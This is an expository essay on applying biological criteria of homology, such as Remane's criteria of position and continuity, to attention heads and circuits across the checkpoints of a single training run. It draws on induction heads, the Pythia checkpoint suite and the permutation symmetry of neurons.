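# Biological homology criteria applied to neural network mechanisms across training

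## Homology in biology and the parts of a network in training

In biology, parts of different organisms are homologous if they are the same part, even if they differ in shape and use. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper all count as forelimbs because they derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor. An insect's wing is also used to fly, but it has a separate origin, so it is not homologous to a bat's wing. Biologists have developed tests for homology over about two centuries.

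A similar problem arises when a neural network is trained. Training changes the network's parameters in many thousands of small steps, and researchers who save copies along the way often report that a mechanism "arose" or "formed" at a certain step. They are then treating something in an early copy and something in a late copy as the same thing. The biologists' tests may offer grounds for this, but biologists designed them for organisms, and nobody appears to have applied the full set to saved copies of a network. Applying them to networks is therefore an argument by analogy, and each step needs its own defence.

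### From Owen's definition to the common ancestor

The English anatomist Richard Owen defined the homologue in 1843, sixteen years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". He defined an analogue as a part of one animal that has the same function as a part of another. Two organs can be both, as bat and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs and analogous because they are used for flight. Owen's definition of a homologue lets function vary freely, which matters for neural networks because researchers mostly identify a network's parts by what they do.

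Owen did not settle what makes two organs "the same". In *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology* (1870), the zoologist Ray Lankester complained that anatomists answered the question by matching real organs to an ideal type for each group of animals, which they had imagined themselves. For an evolutionist, he argued, organs in two animals are homologous if both were inherited from the same organ in a common ancestor. He proposed calling this relation "homogeny". The word did not survive, as *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, an article on the evolution of nerve cells, recounts, but "homology" took on its meaning, and ancestry has been the usual definition since. Some later biologists have proposed concepts based on shared development instead.

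Lankester coined the term "homoplasy", still in use, for close likeness that does not come from a common ancestor. For example, two peoples who have never met may each devise a similar canoe, and that resemblance is homoplastic. If one of those peoples then improves its canoe and the pattern spreads and varies, the variants are homologous with one another because they all derive from one original. Lankester attributed homoplasy to similar forces acting on similar material. Biologists now call its best-known form convergence. He also distinguished homoplasy from analogy, since analogous organs need only share a function and may look nothing alike.

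His most useful example is the heart. Birds and mammals both have two ventricles, the chambers that pump blood out, but their common ancestor very probably had one. The ventricles as a whole are therefore homologous between birds and mammals, but the right ventricles are not. Whether two things are homologous depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Biologists also distinguish a character, the part that keeps its identity, such as the forelimb, from a character state, the form it takes, such as a wing or a flipper.

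Most homology comparisons are between species, but *Homology*, a chapter in *The Philosophy of Biology*, also includes relations between repeated parts of one body and between members of one species at different stages of development. Copies of a network saved during one training run are more like these stages than like different species.

### Remane's criteria

The definition of homology by ancestry is of little direct use to someone comparing two bones, because the ancestor is usually gone. A definition of homology states what makes two parts the same, whereas a criterion is the evidence used to recognise that sameness, and this evidence can mislead. *On the hodological criterion for homology* (Faunes, Botelho and colleagues, 2015) points out that the definition and the criteria can change independently. After Darwin, the definition moved from shared type to shared ancestry, but anatomists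 went on comparing structure and development exactly as before.

The German zoologist Adolf Remane (1898–1976) put the three main working criteria for homology into their standard form in a 1952 book on the foundations of systematics. According to Zachos and Hossfeld, in *Adolf Remane (1898-1976) and his views on systematics*, anatomists had used these criteria before there was a theory of evolution.

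Under the criterion of position, two parts are homologous if they occupy the same place in comparable structures. The thigh bones of a human and a dog meet this criterion because each is the first bone of the hind limb in a mammalian skeleton.

Where position fails, the criterion of special quality may still apply. It requires close similarity in specific features, and more complicated features provide stronger evidence. Remane's example was the notochord, a stiff rod along the back, and the neural tube, the hollow nerve cord above it. Vertebrates and tunicates (sea squirts and their relatives) both have these structures, at least as embryos, though most adult tunicates are sac-like animals fixed to a rock.

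Under the criterion of continuity, parts that differ in both position and structure can still be homologous if intermediate forms connect them. In vertebrates other than mammals, two small bones form the jaw joint. Mammals have a different jaw joint, and two small bones in their middle ear, the malleus and the incus, transmit sound. The ear bones do not look like the jaw bones, but anatomists can trace the transition from jaw to ear in the mammalian embryo and across the series of ancestral species. Remane accepted either stages of one developing animal or a succession of species as intermediates.

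A known weakness of the continuity criterion is that it can link forms with no traits in common. *Fundamentals of Plant Morphology and Plant Evo-Devo (Evolutionary Developmental Morphology)* gives a schematic example of four forms with the traits abc, bcd, cde and def. Each form shares two traits with its neighbour, but abc and def share none. Intermediates therefore prove that two forms are related, but not that they are the same part.

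Remane added three accessory criteria, which bear on how probable a homology is:

- Even simple structures may count as homologous if they occur in many related species.
- The probability rises if the same species also share other similar characters.
- The probability falls the more often the character turns up in species that are certainly unrelated.

Colin Patterson later added a test of conjunction, by which two parts that occur together in one animal cannot be homologues.

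The criteria do not always agree, and some of the worst conflicts arise in nervous systems. Faunes and colleagues list neurons that have similar connections, chemistry and function in different animals but differ in shape, in the density of their ion channels or in the embryonic cells they grow from. They also review a long dispute over the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large region of the forebrain in birds and reptiles. Anatomists first matched it with the layered cortex of mammals because of its connections. Later work, much of it on the genes active during development, led others to match it with the amygdala and its neighbours, but newer gene data again support the match with the cortex. Faunes and colleagues conclude that no criterion is valid for every case, and that a biologist should pick the one suited to the level at which the part is defined. For a brain region they choose connectivity.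 Neuroanatomists dispute that choice, though the advice to fix the level first already follows from Lankester's example of the ventricles.

### Homology before the family tree, or after it

Remane held that anatomists could use his criteria to identify homologies first and then infer phylogeny, the family tree of species, from them. "It is not phylogeny that determines homology but homology that determines phylogeny," he wrote. His critics instead treat a homology as a hypothesis and test it against a tree based on other traits.

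The dispute arises from a threat of circularity, which Roffé describes in *Dynamic Homology and Circularity in Cladistic Analysis*. Biologists reconstruct the evolutionary tree from traits that species share. These traits must be homologous, because non-homologous similarities, such as the wings of birds and insects, are not evidence of common ancestry. But if homologous traits are defined as those inherited from a common ancestor, biologists need the tree to identify the traits they would use to build it.

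In an example adapted from Roffé, species 1 and 2 have white flowers, and species 3 and 4 have purple ones. If 3 and 4 are each other's closest relatives, a single change of colour accounts for the pattern, and purple in the two species is homologous. If 4 is instead closest to 2, the pattern needs at least two changes, and purple may have arisen twice. The flowers are identical in both scenarios, so choosing between them depends on the rest of the data. The standard method, maximum parsimony, selects the tree that requires the fewest changes summed over all characters.

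The usual solution, which Roffé credits to a 1991 paper by de Pinna, is to split the concept in two. A primary homology is a similarity that goes beyond function, such as one of position or composition, and biologists can establish it without a phylogenetic tree. A secondary homology is a similarity that biologists can trace to a common ancestor using the finished tree. Some primary homologies can't be traced this way and turn out to be homoplasies.

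Zachos and Hossfeld find fault with both Remane and his critics. Remane's three accessory criteria presuppose a known phylogeny, as does his continuity criterion when the intermediates are species. That phylogeny has to come from characters other than the one in dispute, or the argument is circular. His critics, however, cannot build a tree without first deciding what counts as one character. No systematist would code the loss of teeth and the loss of limbs as two states of the same character, and they don't need a tree to rule this out. Zachos and Hossfeld exempt continuity through the stages of a developing embryo, which presupposes no phylogeny. This form of the criterion is the closest to the case of a network in training.

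### Training and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training starts from random weights. At each step a program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicted them. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction. If θ stands for the full list of weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one gradient step is

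θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

Optimisers used in practice, such as Adam, rescale each step using a record of past gradients, but the new weights are still the previous weights plus a small correction.

A run is one training of one network, from its starting weights to its final weights. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and often the data order. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one training step.

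The networks that matter here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, and for the variant in which both halves of a layer work in parallel, layer l computes

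x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(x(l)) + MLP(x(l)),

where x is the residual stream. Later layers have access to what earlier layers added because nothing but addition lies between them.

The attention half of a layer consists of several attention heads, the only components that move information between token positions. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for every position up to that one. It compares the query with each key and converts the results into proportions that add up to one, with better matches getting larger shares. It then mixes information from those positions in these proportions and adds the mixture to the current position. A head "attends to" a token when that token gets a large share. The MLP half consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at a position, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and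 adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, back to that position.

The architecture fixes the position of each head and neuron for the whole training run, so head 7 of layer 15 stays in the same place whatever it computes at the time. A feature, which has no fixed position, is a direction in activation space (the space of all values that a vector inside the network can take) that represents a property of the input, such as the text being in French. It may spread over many neurons. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together account for some behaviour. The mechanism is what the components compute and how they compute it.

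Researchers establish mechanisms by intervening on the network. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with a neutral value, such as zero or the component's average output, and observe what goes wrong. Activation patching is a more specific intervention that uses two inputs differing in one respect, such as a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the same sentence about the Colosseum. Researchers store the activations from the first input, then overwrite one component's activation with the stored one while the network processes the second. If the network now places the Colosseum in Paris, that component carried information about the city.

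### Previous-token heads and induction heads

The standard example in work on training is a circuit of two attention heads. Suppose a text contains "Harbour Lane" and, some lines later, "Harbour" again. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it, so at the position of "Lane" it adds the information that "Harbour" came just before. When "Harbour" recurs, the query of an induction head in a later layer matches any position whose preceding token was "Harbour". The induction head therefore attends to "Lane" and raises the probability that "Lane" comes next. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

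Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that this circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head depends on the output of the previous-token head in an earlier layer. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a similar split between layers in a small network trained on item-label pairs. The first layer combines each pair at a single position, and the second finds the matching item and copies its label.

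Olsson and colleagues could not easily trace the circuit in the weights of large networks, so they defined induction heads by a behavioural test. The network receives a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and its output raises the probability of that token (copying). They report that these heads form early in training, during an abrupt change that shows up as a bump in the loss. They also report that the network acquires most of its in-context learning (better prediction the more text it has received) in the same period. When they ablated induction heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. They call their evidence for large models mainly correlational.

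In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) have since used ablation to divide induction heads into two kinds. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy whole words or other units of meaning. With the token induction heads ablated, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

The behavioural test used by Olsson and colleagues sorts heads by what they do, which is how Owen sorted analogues. Two heads that pass it, whether in two networks or in two checkpoints of one run, are therefore analogous by definition, but the test cannot show whether they are also homologous. Olsson and colleagues' earlier description of the induction head, as a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tend to occur together, was vaguer but closer to an anatomist's approach because it gave more weight to structure.

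### The Pythia checkpoints

Studying such questions requires many checkpoints from a known training run, which companies rarely publish. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a suite of language models for this purpose, and the suite has been the main public source for such work. It has eight model sizes, each in two versions. One version was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, models of every size received the same data in the same order.

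| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

Each model has 154 checkpoints: the starting weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a whole run covers about 300 billion.

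Pythia's checkpoints are closely spaced relative to the whole run, but sparse around the point where induction heads are expected to form. Olsson and colleagues put their formation at around 2.5 billion tokens, which corresponds to roughly step 1,200 in Pythia, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The public files therefore offer few intermediate forms of an induction head.

The original suite has only one run per size and version. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds for each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters (the 14M and 31M models joined the suite after the first release). The 45 new runs provide about 7,000 new checkpoints and bring the total for these sizes to fifty runs. A new seed changes the starting weights, the data order and how the training program packs documents into sequences, so runs with different seeds do not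 share identical training examples.

The fifty runs developed in much the same way. Models of all sizes began to give better than random answers at around step 1,000, which van der Wal and colleagues link to the formation of induction heads. They base this link on token counts from earlier studies, not on a search for the heads in each run. Two runs of the 410M model were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss. Answers from different seeds also matched only partly. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5.

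Two training runs with different seeds start from unrelated random weights, so an induction head in one shares no common ancestor, in any ordinary sense, with an induction head in the other. The two heads are like Lankester's two canoes. The shared architecture corresponds to the similar material, and the shared kind of text corresponds to the similar force.

### What a date of origin presupposes

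The case is harder within a single run, because the early head and the late head might be the same part. In an invented example, a head in layer 5 of the 160M model passes the induction test at step 2,000. By step 143,000 it no longer passes, but a head in layer 6 does. A researcher who defines the mechanism as whatever passes the test will say that it arose by step 2,000 and later moved. A researcher who identifies it with the layer 6 head will say that it arose much later, after a similar mechanism in layer 5 had disappeared. Both have the same measurements, and denser checkpoints would narrow each date but would not help them choose between the two dates.

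The difficulty remains even when the slot is fixed, because one head might pass the test at both steps while depending on a different previous-token head each time. The induction head would then be a candidate for homology, but the circuit as a whole would be one only in part, if at all, much as with the ventricles of birds and mammals. The dates given for "the induction circuit" and "the induction head" could differ by tens of thousands of steps.

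Roffé's circle can also arise here. A researcher might call the early head a first form of the late one because the two behave alike, then cite the early head as evidence that the behaviour has a single continuous history. To avoid this, the researcher needs evidence of identity other than that likeness, such as where the head sits, which components it works with, or what the checkpoints in between contain. A part originates at the first training step at which it exists, and finding that step requires a rule for what counts as the same part at the steps before and after it. In practice the rule is often just a threshold on a behavioural score, so the resulting date is when an ability appeared, which may not be when the part did.

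## What descent and sameness of a part can mean in a training run

Before researchers can call two parts of a network homologous, they have to decide what in a training run corresponds to an organism, an ancestor, a generation and a character. The literature that compares training with biology has not settled this. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) describes it as unclear which aspects of a network's learning resemble evolution and which resemble learning within one lifetime. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training from scratch may be more like a simulation of evolution, because most networks start from random weights, whereas an adult learns a new concept with a brain that evolution and development have already shaped. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) treats training as covering several timescales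 at once, from changes at synapses to development and even evolution.

### One individual or a line of descent

Two readings of a training run are useful for comparing checkpoints. The run can be the development of one individual, with checkpoints as its stages, or a lineage, in which the network at each step is the offspring of the network at the previous step.

| In biology | Run as development | Run as lineage |
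|---|---|---|
| Organism | The network throughout the run | The network at one step |
| Ancestor | None within the run | The network at any earlier step |
| Generation | None within the run | One training step |
| Character | A mechanism that lasts from stage to stage | A mechanism that passes from parent to offspring |
| "Homologous" | The same part at two ages | The same part by inheritance |

The lineage reading sounds closer to the standard definition of homology, which requires that a common ancestor had the same part. But Ramsey and Peterson (2012), in *Sameness in Biology*, point out that this definition fails when one organism is the other's ancestor. If a trait first appears in X, and Y descends from X, no common ancestor of X and Y had the trait, yet denying that it is homologous in the two would be a mistake. Any two checkpoints of one run are related in this way. If an induction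 head first appears at step 2,000, no earlier network had it, so under the standard definition it could not be homologous with the head at step 143,000. Ramsey and Peterson instead require continuity, meaning that every organism on the path between the two has the trait, and this requirement makes sense for a training run.

A second difficulty is that nothing in a training run reproduces. An animal builds its parts anew from a single cell, whereas an optimiser adjusts a network's existing weights in place. In a 2007 article also titled *Homology*, the zoologists Nikolaus Szucsich and Christian Wirkner call a pattern robust if it reappears in generation after generation, and stable if it continues unbroken through one organism's life. A training run shows only stability. It also has no population of variants for selection to act on, since each step has a single successor and the gradient sets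 the direction of change.

Treating training as development also has problems. An embryo's genome largely sets the course of its development, while a network gets most of its direction from the training data. *Higher Structures in Deep Learning* (2026) offers a rival mapping, in which the genotype is a description of the architecture, the phenotype is the working network, and development is the procedure that builds the network from the description. Under this mapping, development would be over before training began.

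For a single run, the development reading still seems better, because it does not require generations, which a single run lacks. The lineage reading becomes useful once a run splits into branches. Using both need not be inconsistent. Brigandt's *Homology: The Radiation of a Concept* describes a similar practice in biology, where each field prefers the concept of homology that serves its own goals.

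### Slots descend, mechanisms may not

Every weight at step t+1 is the weight at step t plus an update. Each weight therefore has exactly one predecessor at every earlier step, back to its random starting value. A slot, such as head 7 of layer 15, is a fixed group of weights, so it also has exactly one predecessor at every earlier step.

Brigandt (2001), in *Homology and the Origin of Correspondence*, explains why biologists can seldom trace parts so easily. When a cell copies its DNA, each strand is the template for a new one, so every site in the copy corresponds to a particular site in the original. Copying creates this correspondence, and likeness between the two sequences is only evidence of it. Body parts do not copy themselves, so a change to a mammal's mammary glands does not cause the same change in her daughter's. Their glands resemble each other because factors in the fertilised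 egg that the mother grew from also shape the daughter.

Ramsey and Peterson imagine organisms that form directly from their parents' adult bodies, using them as templates. A part in the offspring would then be the same as a part in the parent simply because it was copied from it. They set this case aside because no animal develops that way, but it describes the weights in a training run fairly well. Weights are even easier to trace than DNA, because they keep their positions in ordinary training, while insertions and deletions can make it hard to match one DNA site with another.

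Descent thus holds for every slot in a run, whatever the slot computes, which is why it says so little about mechanisms. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) gives the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Depending on its weights, it can compute AND, OR or XOR (true if exactly one input is on). One way to build it is to make hidden neuron 1 output h₁ = 1 if at least one input is on, and hidden neuron 2 output h₂ = 1 only if both are. The output neuron then computes

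output = 1 if w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

With (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) the network computes OR, with (0, 1) it computes AND, and with (1, −1) it computes XOR. Suppose that training changes only w₂, from 0 to −1. The network goes from OR to XOR, but hidden neuron 1 computes the same function as before. So only part of the mechanism has persisted, although every weight descends from its predecessor in the same way.

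A late mechanism descends from an early one if training kept the early one and modified it, but it is new if training took the early one apart and assembled a similar one from other weights. Both histories consist of the same kind of small updates, so the formula for a training step does not show which one occurred.

A late mechanism can descend from an early one even if it would have formed without the early one. Ramsey and Peterson make the same point about animals. Velvet worms and arthropods might have evolved eyes separately if their common ancestor had lacked them, but that does not affect whether they actually inherited their eyes. Likewise, someone who dies of a bullet wound was killed by the bullet, even if a heart attack was 99% likely to come next. Induction heads seem to form in most runs, so a network that lost its induction head early on might well form another. This would not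 show that the late head in an undisturbed run was new.

Gaps raise a related problem. A head might pass the induction test at step 5,000, fail it at step 10,000 and pass it again at step 20,000. Ramsey and Peterson accept a gap in a trait if the level directly beneath it, such as the developmental process that produces it, continues across the gap. They need this rule for cases like fungus-growing ants, whose workers are sterile, so no worker descends from another worker.

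They do not consider continuity of the genes alone sufficient for homology. The gene PAX6 has a role in the eyes of both insects and vertebrates, but their common ancestor had nothing resembling these eyes, so the eyes are not homologous. Networks need a similar restriction because the weights always persist through training. If that were enough to link a mechanism before and after a period when it was absent, it would be enough in every such case. Something at a level between the weights and the behaviour would have to persist, such as the head's connection to a particular previous-token head.

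### Which networks have a common ancestor

If two mechanisms come from different checkpoints of the same run, the earlier network is the ancestor of the later one. Since there is a single line of descent, the only question is whether the mechanism lasted from one checkpoint to the other.

Two runs can also branch from a shared checkpoint, when a researcher copies it and trains each copy further, perhaps on different data. Fine-tuned versions of one language model are related in this way. This is the closest training comes to a comparison between species, because the checkpoint is a common ancestor in the full sense. A mechanism that was present in the checkpoint and survives in both branches is homologous between them.

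A mechanism that forms in both branches only after the split is not homologous, even if it sits in the same slot each time and the slots themselves are homologous. Biologists often call this parallelism if shared internal constraints produced the likeness, and convergence if only similar outside pressures did. The timing of the split also matters. Two runs with the same starting weights but different data orders branch at step 0, when their common ancestor has no trained mechanism to pass on. Experiments with branched runs can use these differences to distinguish inheritance from relearning.

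Two runs from different seeds normally have no common ancestor, so any similarity between their mechanisms is homoplasy, even if the attention heads involved have the same layer and head index. Such similarity may be common. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews findings of similar representations in networks with different random starting weights, though it adds that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

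*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of this "universality", in which networks learn the same algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form in which the internal representations also converge. Even the strong form would not make the mechanisms homologous, and it would make homology harder to establish within a run, because a mechanism that training tends to produce could easily arise twice.

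*Measuring Neural Network Similarity* uses "homology" in another sense, for architectures with a common design heritage, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image-recognition networks from one family. It treats similarities between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which classify images using quite different designs, as homoplasy. In this sense, two Pythia models of the same size but with different seeds are homologous because they share a design. This kind of ancestry applies to the engineers' designs, not to anything the networks learned.

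### Homologous as what

A claim of homology is incomplete unless it specifies the respect in which two things are the same. Bird and bat wings, for example, are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings. The zoologist Brian Hall, quoted by Ramsey and Peterson, therefore wanted biologists always to write "homologous as limbs", "homologous as digits" and so on.

Biologists call this addition the conditional phrase. Szucsich and Wirkner note that some biologists supply it by naming a group of animals, as in "homologous as tetrapod limbs" (tetrapods are the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants). That presupposes a family tree and leaves out repeated parts of one body. Szucsich and Wirkner prefer to describe exactly what the two parts share. In the forelimbs of a human and a cat, they would call the bone pattern homologous, rather than the limbs as a whole. The pattern has one upper bone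 jointed to a parallel pair, with the bones of the hand or paw beyond.

An attention head needs the same treatment. If a head passes the induction test at steps 2,000 and 143,000 but has changed its previous-token head in between, "it is the same head" could mean at least three things:

- As a slot, the head is homologous at the two steps, which is trivially true.
- As an induction head, it is homologous if it went on matching and copying throughout, which checkpoints in between could support or refute.
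- As one half of a particular two-head circuit, it is not homologous, because its partner changed.

Researchers don't need the term "partial homology" if they state the respect in which parts are homologous. If a circuit keeps its induction head but changes its previous-token head, a researcher can say that the matching and copying are homologous and the connection between the two heads is not. Szucsich and Wirkner reject "partial homology" for this reason. They also note that the shared pattern usually shrinks as more parts are compared. For example, two checkpoints of a Pythia run may agree in which tokens a head attends to, how strongly it copies and which heads it reads from, though possibly none of these is the same across all 154 checkpoints.

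### Concepts that do not need a family tree

Some biologists have defined homology without referring to ancestry between species, so their concepts are natural candidates for use within a single training run. Under Günter Wagner's "biological homology concept" of 1989, two structures are homologous if they "share a set of developmental constraints" that come from local, self-regulating processes in the forming organ. The structures may belong to the same individual or to different ones. A developmental constraint is a bias or limit on the forms that development can produce. For example, several groups of land vertebrates that lost digits lost them in a regular pattern.

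Brigandt objects that the definition is circular. To find out whether two forelimbs share a constraint, a biologist might compare how easily each can lose a certain digit, but this requires already knowing which digits correspond. He adds that the definition does not separate homology from analogy in the usual way. Ramsey and Peterson also raise the practical objection that palaeontologists would have to know how a fossil bone developed before they could call it homologous with anything.

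This problem is worse in a network because the obvious constraints come from the architecture. For example, an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Induction heads from different seeds share this constraint, so Wagner's definition could count them as homologous even though they arose independently. His idea of self-regulation may be more useful. If researchers damaged a mechanism and further training restored it in the same place, that would be some evidence of its individuality. Later work on character identity mechanisms takes up this idea.

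Minelli and Fusco (2013), in their chapter *Homology*, treat sameness across developmental time separately from sameness across evolutionary time and across the space of one body. They cite a 1990 paper by Breidbach and Kutsch on the homology of individual motor neurons in larval and adult insects. A motor neuron that survives metamorphosis is the same cell throughout, even if it later drives a different muscle, just as an attention head keeps its position in the network while its function changes. The development reading calls for this sameness across developmental time, but naming the relation does not give us a rule for deciding when a mechanism has lasted.

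Szucsich and Wirkner come closer to such a rule. They call a pattern homologous if it had a single evolutionary origin and was transmitted robustly along diverging lineages. A pattern is a system of components with connections and interactions among them, which is nearly how researchers define a circuit. Only what stays unchanged counts as homologous. They describe changes using the concept of a character, which passes from one state to another. For an induction head, a researcher might list "attends to the token after the previous occurrence" as the maintained pattern and record the strengthening of its copying as a change of state.

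This definition fits branched runs with little adjustment, since copying the checkpoint duplicates the pattern and the copies then change separately. It does not strictly cover a single run, which has no diverging lineages, and Szucsich and Wirkner leave comparisons between developmental stages to the character concept. Their notion of stability can extend the definition to a single run. Two checkpoints then contain the same mechanism if a stated pattern of components and interactions continued from one to the other, with each training step carrying it over from the previous weights. Of the concepts considered here, this one suits training best because it applies directly to circuits and distinguishes inherited patterns from merely similar ones, although researchers must still choose the pattern.

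### The objection that networks have no heredity

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) contrasts neural networks, which developers train from scratch for each major update, with biological systems, which have evolved efficient ways to pass knowledge from one generation to the next. The biological vocabulary would not apply to a training run if its checkpoints also lacked inheritance.

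In his section, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador contrasts GPT-4, which did not build on the representations that GPT-3 had learned, with animals, which inherit what their ancestors acquired through evolution in a highly compressed form. Specifying every connection in a human brain might take 10¹⁵ bits, while the genome has only about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. The genome is too small to list every connection, so it must contain general rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He regards evolution as an outer loop of learning across generations and an individual's learning as an inner loop, and current networks mostly have only the inner loop.

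This is largely right about successive models, and it agrees with the conclusion about different seeds. But each checkpoint inherits every weight from the one before it, including everything the network has learned so far. Zador proposes a "Lamarckian" form of inheritance for future systems, in which learned abilities pass directly to the next generation. Successive checkpoints already have something like it, and so do the fine-tuned descendants of one model.

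Zador also describes how the genome's rules guide an animal's development and prepare its brain for learning, whereas a network starts from random weights. The reply on this point is weaker. The architecture limits what can form, and some choices may settle early. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* describes networks that learn whether each neuron should be excitatory or inhibitory. It compares early switches between the two with cell differentiation in an embryo, and accepts them only if they stop early. The measure of how undecided the neurons were fell below 0.01 within the first quarter of training, long before the network had finished learning its task. But that measure was itself a loss term, so the early commitment probably results partly from the design. It is not good evidence that ordinary language models develop under similar constraints.

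Inheritance between checkpoints also doesn't require a network to rebuild its parts, which changes what their persistence can show. An animal lineage has to build its forelimbs again in every generation, so their return over millions of years needs an explanation, and inheritance provides one. A weight stays the same unless an update changes it. If a head computes the same thing at steps 100,000 and 101,000, that may be because the network still benefits from it, or only because training has not yet disturbed it. Ablating the head at the later step would help to show which.

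## The criterion of position

Remane's criterion of position compares parts by the place they occupy. For a thigh bone there is little doubt about what "place" means, but a part of a network can have a place in three senses:

- Its index is its number within a layer, such as head 7 or neuron 300.
- Its depth is the layer it belongs to, either as a plain count or as a fraction of the whole. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 both lie at half depth.
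- Its connections are the components it reads from and the components that read from it.

Comparing the positions of two components by index, depth or connections can give different results. Suppose the induction head is head 3 of layer 5 in one network and head 9 of layer 6 in another. The heads have different indices but nearly the same depth, and their connections match if each reads from a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

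### Geoffroy's principle of connections

In 1818, a generation before Owen defined the homologue, the French anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire proposed matching organs by their connections, by which he meant the position, relations and dependencies of the parts. According to Russell's *Form and Function*, a history of the study of animal form, Geoffroy thought that his colleagues relied on a vague feeling for likeness, and he wanted an explicit principle. Under his rule, the human hand and the forefoot of a quadruped are the same part because each comes fourth along the forelimb. An organ can be atrophied or lost, he wrote, "but not transposed".

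Under this principle, only the relations among parts mattered to Geoffroy, so form and orientation counted for little. The main nerve cord runs along the belly in insects and along the back in vertebrates, but Geoffroy argued that an insect turned on its back has its organs in the vertebrate order. An attention head's index is rather like an animal's orientation, because changing either leaves the relations among the parts intact.

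Geoffroy did not keep to his own principle. The organs of a fish's trunk lie crowded under its head, so he assumed that the whole trunk could slide along the backbone and applied the principle only within the trunk. Russell points out that this contradicts the principle. Geoffroy also identified the breastbone of a fish partly by treating gills as lungs, which is a comparison of function. He matched the bones of a fish's gill cover with the small bones of the mammalian ear, largely because of their order, but two of those ear bones derive from the jaw joint.

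*Anatomical network analysis*, a modern version of the idea, represents a skeleton as a graph, with bones as nodes and the contacts between them as links. *Trophic ecology outweighed intrinsic constraints in shaping skull evolution* applies it to extinct relatives of mammals. A circuit in a neural network is already a graph, but its links are harder to establish than contacts between bones, which can be seen. In a transformer, every head can read whatever any earlier layer added to the residual stream, so the architecture allows nearly all the possible connections. Researchers have to measure which of them matter, usually by intervening, and they usually choose the behaviour to measure first. Function can therefore influence the choice of connections, as it did with Geoffroy's gills.

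### Permutation symmetry

The index has no meaning across seeds because the order of the neurons in a layer makes no difference to the output. A small example shows why. Network A has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by that neuron's outgoing weight. Network B is network A with its neurons swapped. For the input (2, 1) they compute:

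| Network | Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Result | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A | 2 | (3, −1) | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 1 | (3, −1) | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 2 | (1, 2) | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Network A outputs 2 × 4 + (−1) × 3 = 5, and network B outputs (−1) × 3 + 2 × 4 = 5. Their outputs also match on every other input, because the order of the terms does not change a sum. The outgoing weights must be swapped along with the neurons. Otherwise, network B would output 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2.

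Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the general form. Let W and b be the incoming weights and biases of a layer, V the incoming weights of the next layer, and P a permutation matrix, which reorders a list without changing its entries. Then the replacement

W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, V′ = VPᵀ

leaves the network's output unchanged for all inputs, because Pᵀ undoes the reordering. A layer of d neurons has d! (d × (d − 1) × … × 1) possible orders. For a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements.

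Attention heads within a layer can also be reordered without changing what the network computes, because the layer adds up their outputs. The 12 heads in one layer of Pythia 160M have about 479 million possible orders. Layers are not interchangeable in this way, because each one works on what the earlier ones have added. A component's depth can therefore be informative even though its index within a layer is arbitrary.

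Ainsworth and colleagues note that only the seed determines which of the equivalent arrangements a run ends in. If head 7 of layer 15 is an induction head in one run, there is no reason to expect one at head 7 rather than head 2 of that layer in another run.

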